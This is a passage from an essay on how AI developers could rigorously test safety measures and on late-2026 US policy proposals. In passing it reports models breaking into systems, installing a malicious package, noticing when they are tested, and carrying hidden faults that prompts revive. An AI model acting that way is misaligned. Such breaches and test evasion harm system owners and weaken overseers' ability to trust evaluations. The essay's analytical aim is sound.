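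One pair of models is rarely enough, because chance affects how each training run turns out. In Dubiński's experiment with the Hitler persona, inoculation suppressed the fault in seven of ten runs. If a measure fails in 30 per cent of runs, a team that trains three models has a 34 per cent chance of seeing three successes (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and may then conclude that the measure always works. The team would need nine runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Asking one model thousands of questions doesn't solve this problem, because all the answers come from a single training run.

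Few companies could afford to train their largest model nine times. They could repeat the comparison on small models and then train one matched pair at full size. A company that uses ten measures together could also test them by leaving out one at a time. This would take eleven versions, including one with all ten measures, while testing every combination would take 1,024. Leaving out one at a time would miss some interactions between measures, but it would show which measures the company could not drop.

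Next, the developer should write down which outcomes it will measure before it sees any results. Otherwise it can run twenty tests and report only the three that make the safety practice look best. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American heart and lung trials in 2015. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when investigators had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. The trials come from different periods, and treatments may have become harder to improve on, but registration very likely contributed to such a large drop.

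Machine-learning researchers have experimented with registering studies in advance. At a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, reviewers assessed proposals before there were any results. But registration has not become normal practice, and tests of AI safety measures seem to skip it more often than any other step.

Anthropic's decision to leave the impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training shows why a test's main outcome should be named in advance. The company compared versions of the model trained with and without the tasks, but only on general alignment tests. The tasks were meant to teach the model to stop when it had no permitted way forward. If Anthropic had named that behaviour as the main outcome, it would have had to build a test for it, and might have discovered before release what it later found in a simulation.

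The developer should also decide how many tests to run. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that result is the *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail once in every thousand tasks, which would be a thousand failures a day if users gave it a million such tasks daily. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the same calculation, nine successful flights alone rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent.

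Outside testers should then repeat the tests and add some of their own, ideally without knowing which model received the measure. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests companies' models. But its finding that safety rules had become harder to get around came from comparing different generations of models, so it can't show which safeguard made the difference. To test that, developers would have to give outsiders two matched models, one with the safeguard and one without.

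A measure that worked on one model also needs checking on each new model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Fatal accidents followed. Anthropic has run the same two simulated scenarios on eight of its models, which is a good start, but it was comparing whole models. To learn whether a particular measure still works, Anthropic would have to train some of those models without that measure.

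Developers can test a safety measure by removing it and watching for the problem to return, the AI equivalent of Vienna's winter without autopsies and the deaths that followed in April. They can do this more safely than the hospital could by using a simulation. It is easiest with monitors and filters, which they can switch off without retraining anything. Removal can also reveal that a part does harm. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5's written reasoning from its monitor, the monitor flagged far more of the model's actions.

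Lastly, someone has to publish the cases where a measure fails. Researchers studying inoculation have done this well. Dubiński and colleagues described the prompts that revived hidden faults, and Africa and Holmes reported that their invented word barely reduced agreement with users' mistakes. Commercial audits need explicit rules. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that an auditor's final report link each conclusion to its evidence, explain conflicting results, and list conditions the auditor did not test and material it could not see. The company and an oversight body would both receive the full report, so the company could not hide an unwelcome finding.

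Different groups have taken inoculation prompting through several of these steps in separate studies, mostly on models that nobody uses commercially. No published study seems to have taken any one measure through all six steps.

A measure could pass all these tests and still leave a system unsafe. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the danger comes from how the parts and the people interact. Claude's break-ins required both a model that ignored warning signs and a misconfigured network. A good test therefore includes the monitors, the staff and the internet connection as well as the model.

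### Who pays and who gets the blame

A safety measure takes up the developer's computing time and staff, and sometimes makes the product less pleasant, as with the training tasks that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5. Many of the people a measure protects are strangers to the company, such as the owners of the systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package. They had no say in how Anthropic trained the model, just as the women in Vienna had no say in how their doctors washed their hands.

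Suppose a measure costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm on average, so it is worth having. If the company would bear only 5 per cent of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, adopting the measure saves it $5 million and costs it $10 million. The company comes out ahead only if it would bear more than 10 per cent. A sensible firm can therefore reject a measure without doubting that it works. A rival that skips the measure also gets to market sooner.

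A company may also be blamed for not adopting a safety measure sooner. If harmful behaviour falls after the measure is introduced, customers and courts may ask why the company didn't act earlier, much as Michaelis asked himself about his niece. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report possible design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer may later use the messages in court. A company that looks for dangers and records them can therefore end up worse off than one that never looked.

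Their remedy is to make every developer keep such records and to let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. Having no records would then become a risk in itself. This would suit unexplained measures, because a company that had ignored a cheap safeguard its rivals had tested and adopted would struggle to defend itself by saying that nobody knew how the safeguard worked.

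Companies may copy one another's safeguards just to look careful. Kroll and colleagues complain that AI developers already perform "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documents that nobody has linked to safer outcomes. The Vienna students who all dipped their fingers in one bowl of weak disinfectant were performing a similar ritual. Companies also gain from appearing safe. *We have no science of safe AI*, which Janků, Reddel and colleagues wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model, accused them of "safety-washing", meaning presenting improvements in ability as progress on safety. Requiring companies to record test results with and without each safeguard would make both kinds of pretence harder.

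### Promises and proposals in December 2026

A rule can require a practice, a result or an explanation. The authorities in Vienna could have ordered doctors to wash their hands, ordered the clinic to keep deaths below 2 per cent, or demanded proof of how washing worked. Inspectors can easily check a practice, but staff may follow it carelessly. Requiring a result leaves people free to find better methods but tempts them to cheat. Staff at the first clinic used to move dying women to other wards, which would have helped the clinic meet a target. Demanding an explanation would have kept chlorine out of the clinic.

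On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal duties. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everything.

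Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to each form their internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

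These are mostly practices. The accord names one result, that models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, but attaches no penalty to it. The timing is also awkward, because the auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards they might audit against. Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. Still, the accord doesn't prevent an auditor from asking for matched models and publishing the answer, which could turn a promised practice into evidence.

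Three proposals are before Congress, and none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and they differ in what else they would require of companies.

| Proposal or decision | Main requirement | Kind of requirement |
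|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board review, all voluntary | Practice |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Mostly practice |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Result |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when models harm outsiders | Practice and result |
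| Anthropic's delay | At least six more weeks before the next large training run | Practice |

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its July version as concentrating on audits, incident reports and published risk plans, which are close to the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. MONITOR goes much further by requiring approval, so it depends on the quality of the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often detect when they are being tested. If the regulator's tests miss a fault, its approval could falsely reassure people.

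The liability in the SAFE AI draft would avoid part of this problem, because a court can look at harm that has actually happened. Companies would also expect to pay for more of the damage, which would make more safeguards worth paying for. But liability would come too late to protect people injured in the first serious failure, and most of the draft's provisions would not start for eighteen months.

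None of these main provisions requires companies to explain why a safeguard works, which seems right for now. A law also should not prescribe inoculation prompting or any other particular training method, since a better version may appear within months. Legislators could require companies to test every new generation of models with and without each safeguard, and to report the failures. Such a rule would have been useful in Vienna both before and after October 1847, because it would not have depended on the theory that matter from corpses caused childbed fever.

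Regulators who want an argument as well as test results could ask for a safety case, which Janků and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company could argue that its model lacks the abilities needed to cause one, or that its controls would stop the model even if it misbehaved. Neither argument requires a complete explanation of how the model works internally.

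Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next large model until January to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the decision. It will also wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and has paused the general release of such models until its filters against misuse improve. Of these three measures, only the release pause depends on a result rather than a set waiting period.

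The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which gives everyone else very little extra time. The delay could be more useful if the company used it to run comparisons it would otherwise have skipped. Six weeks is long enough to train many small models with and without a safeguard.
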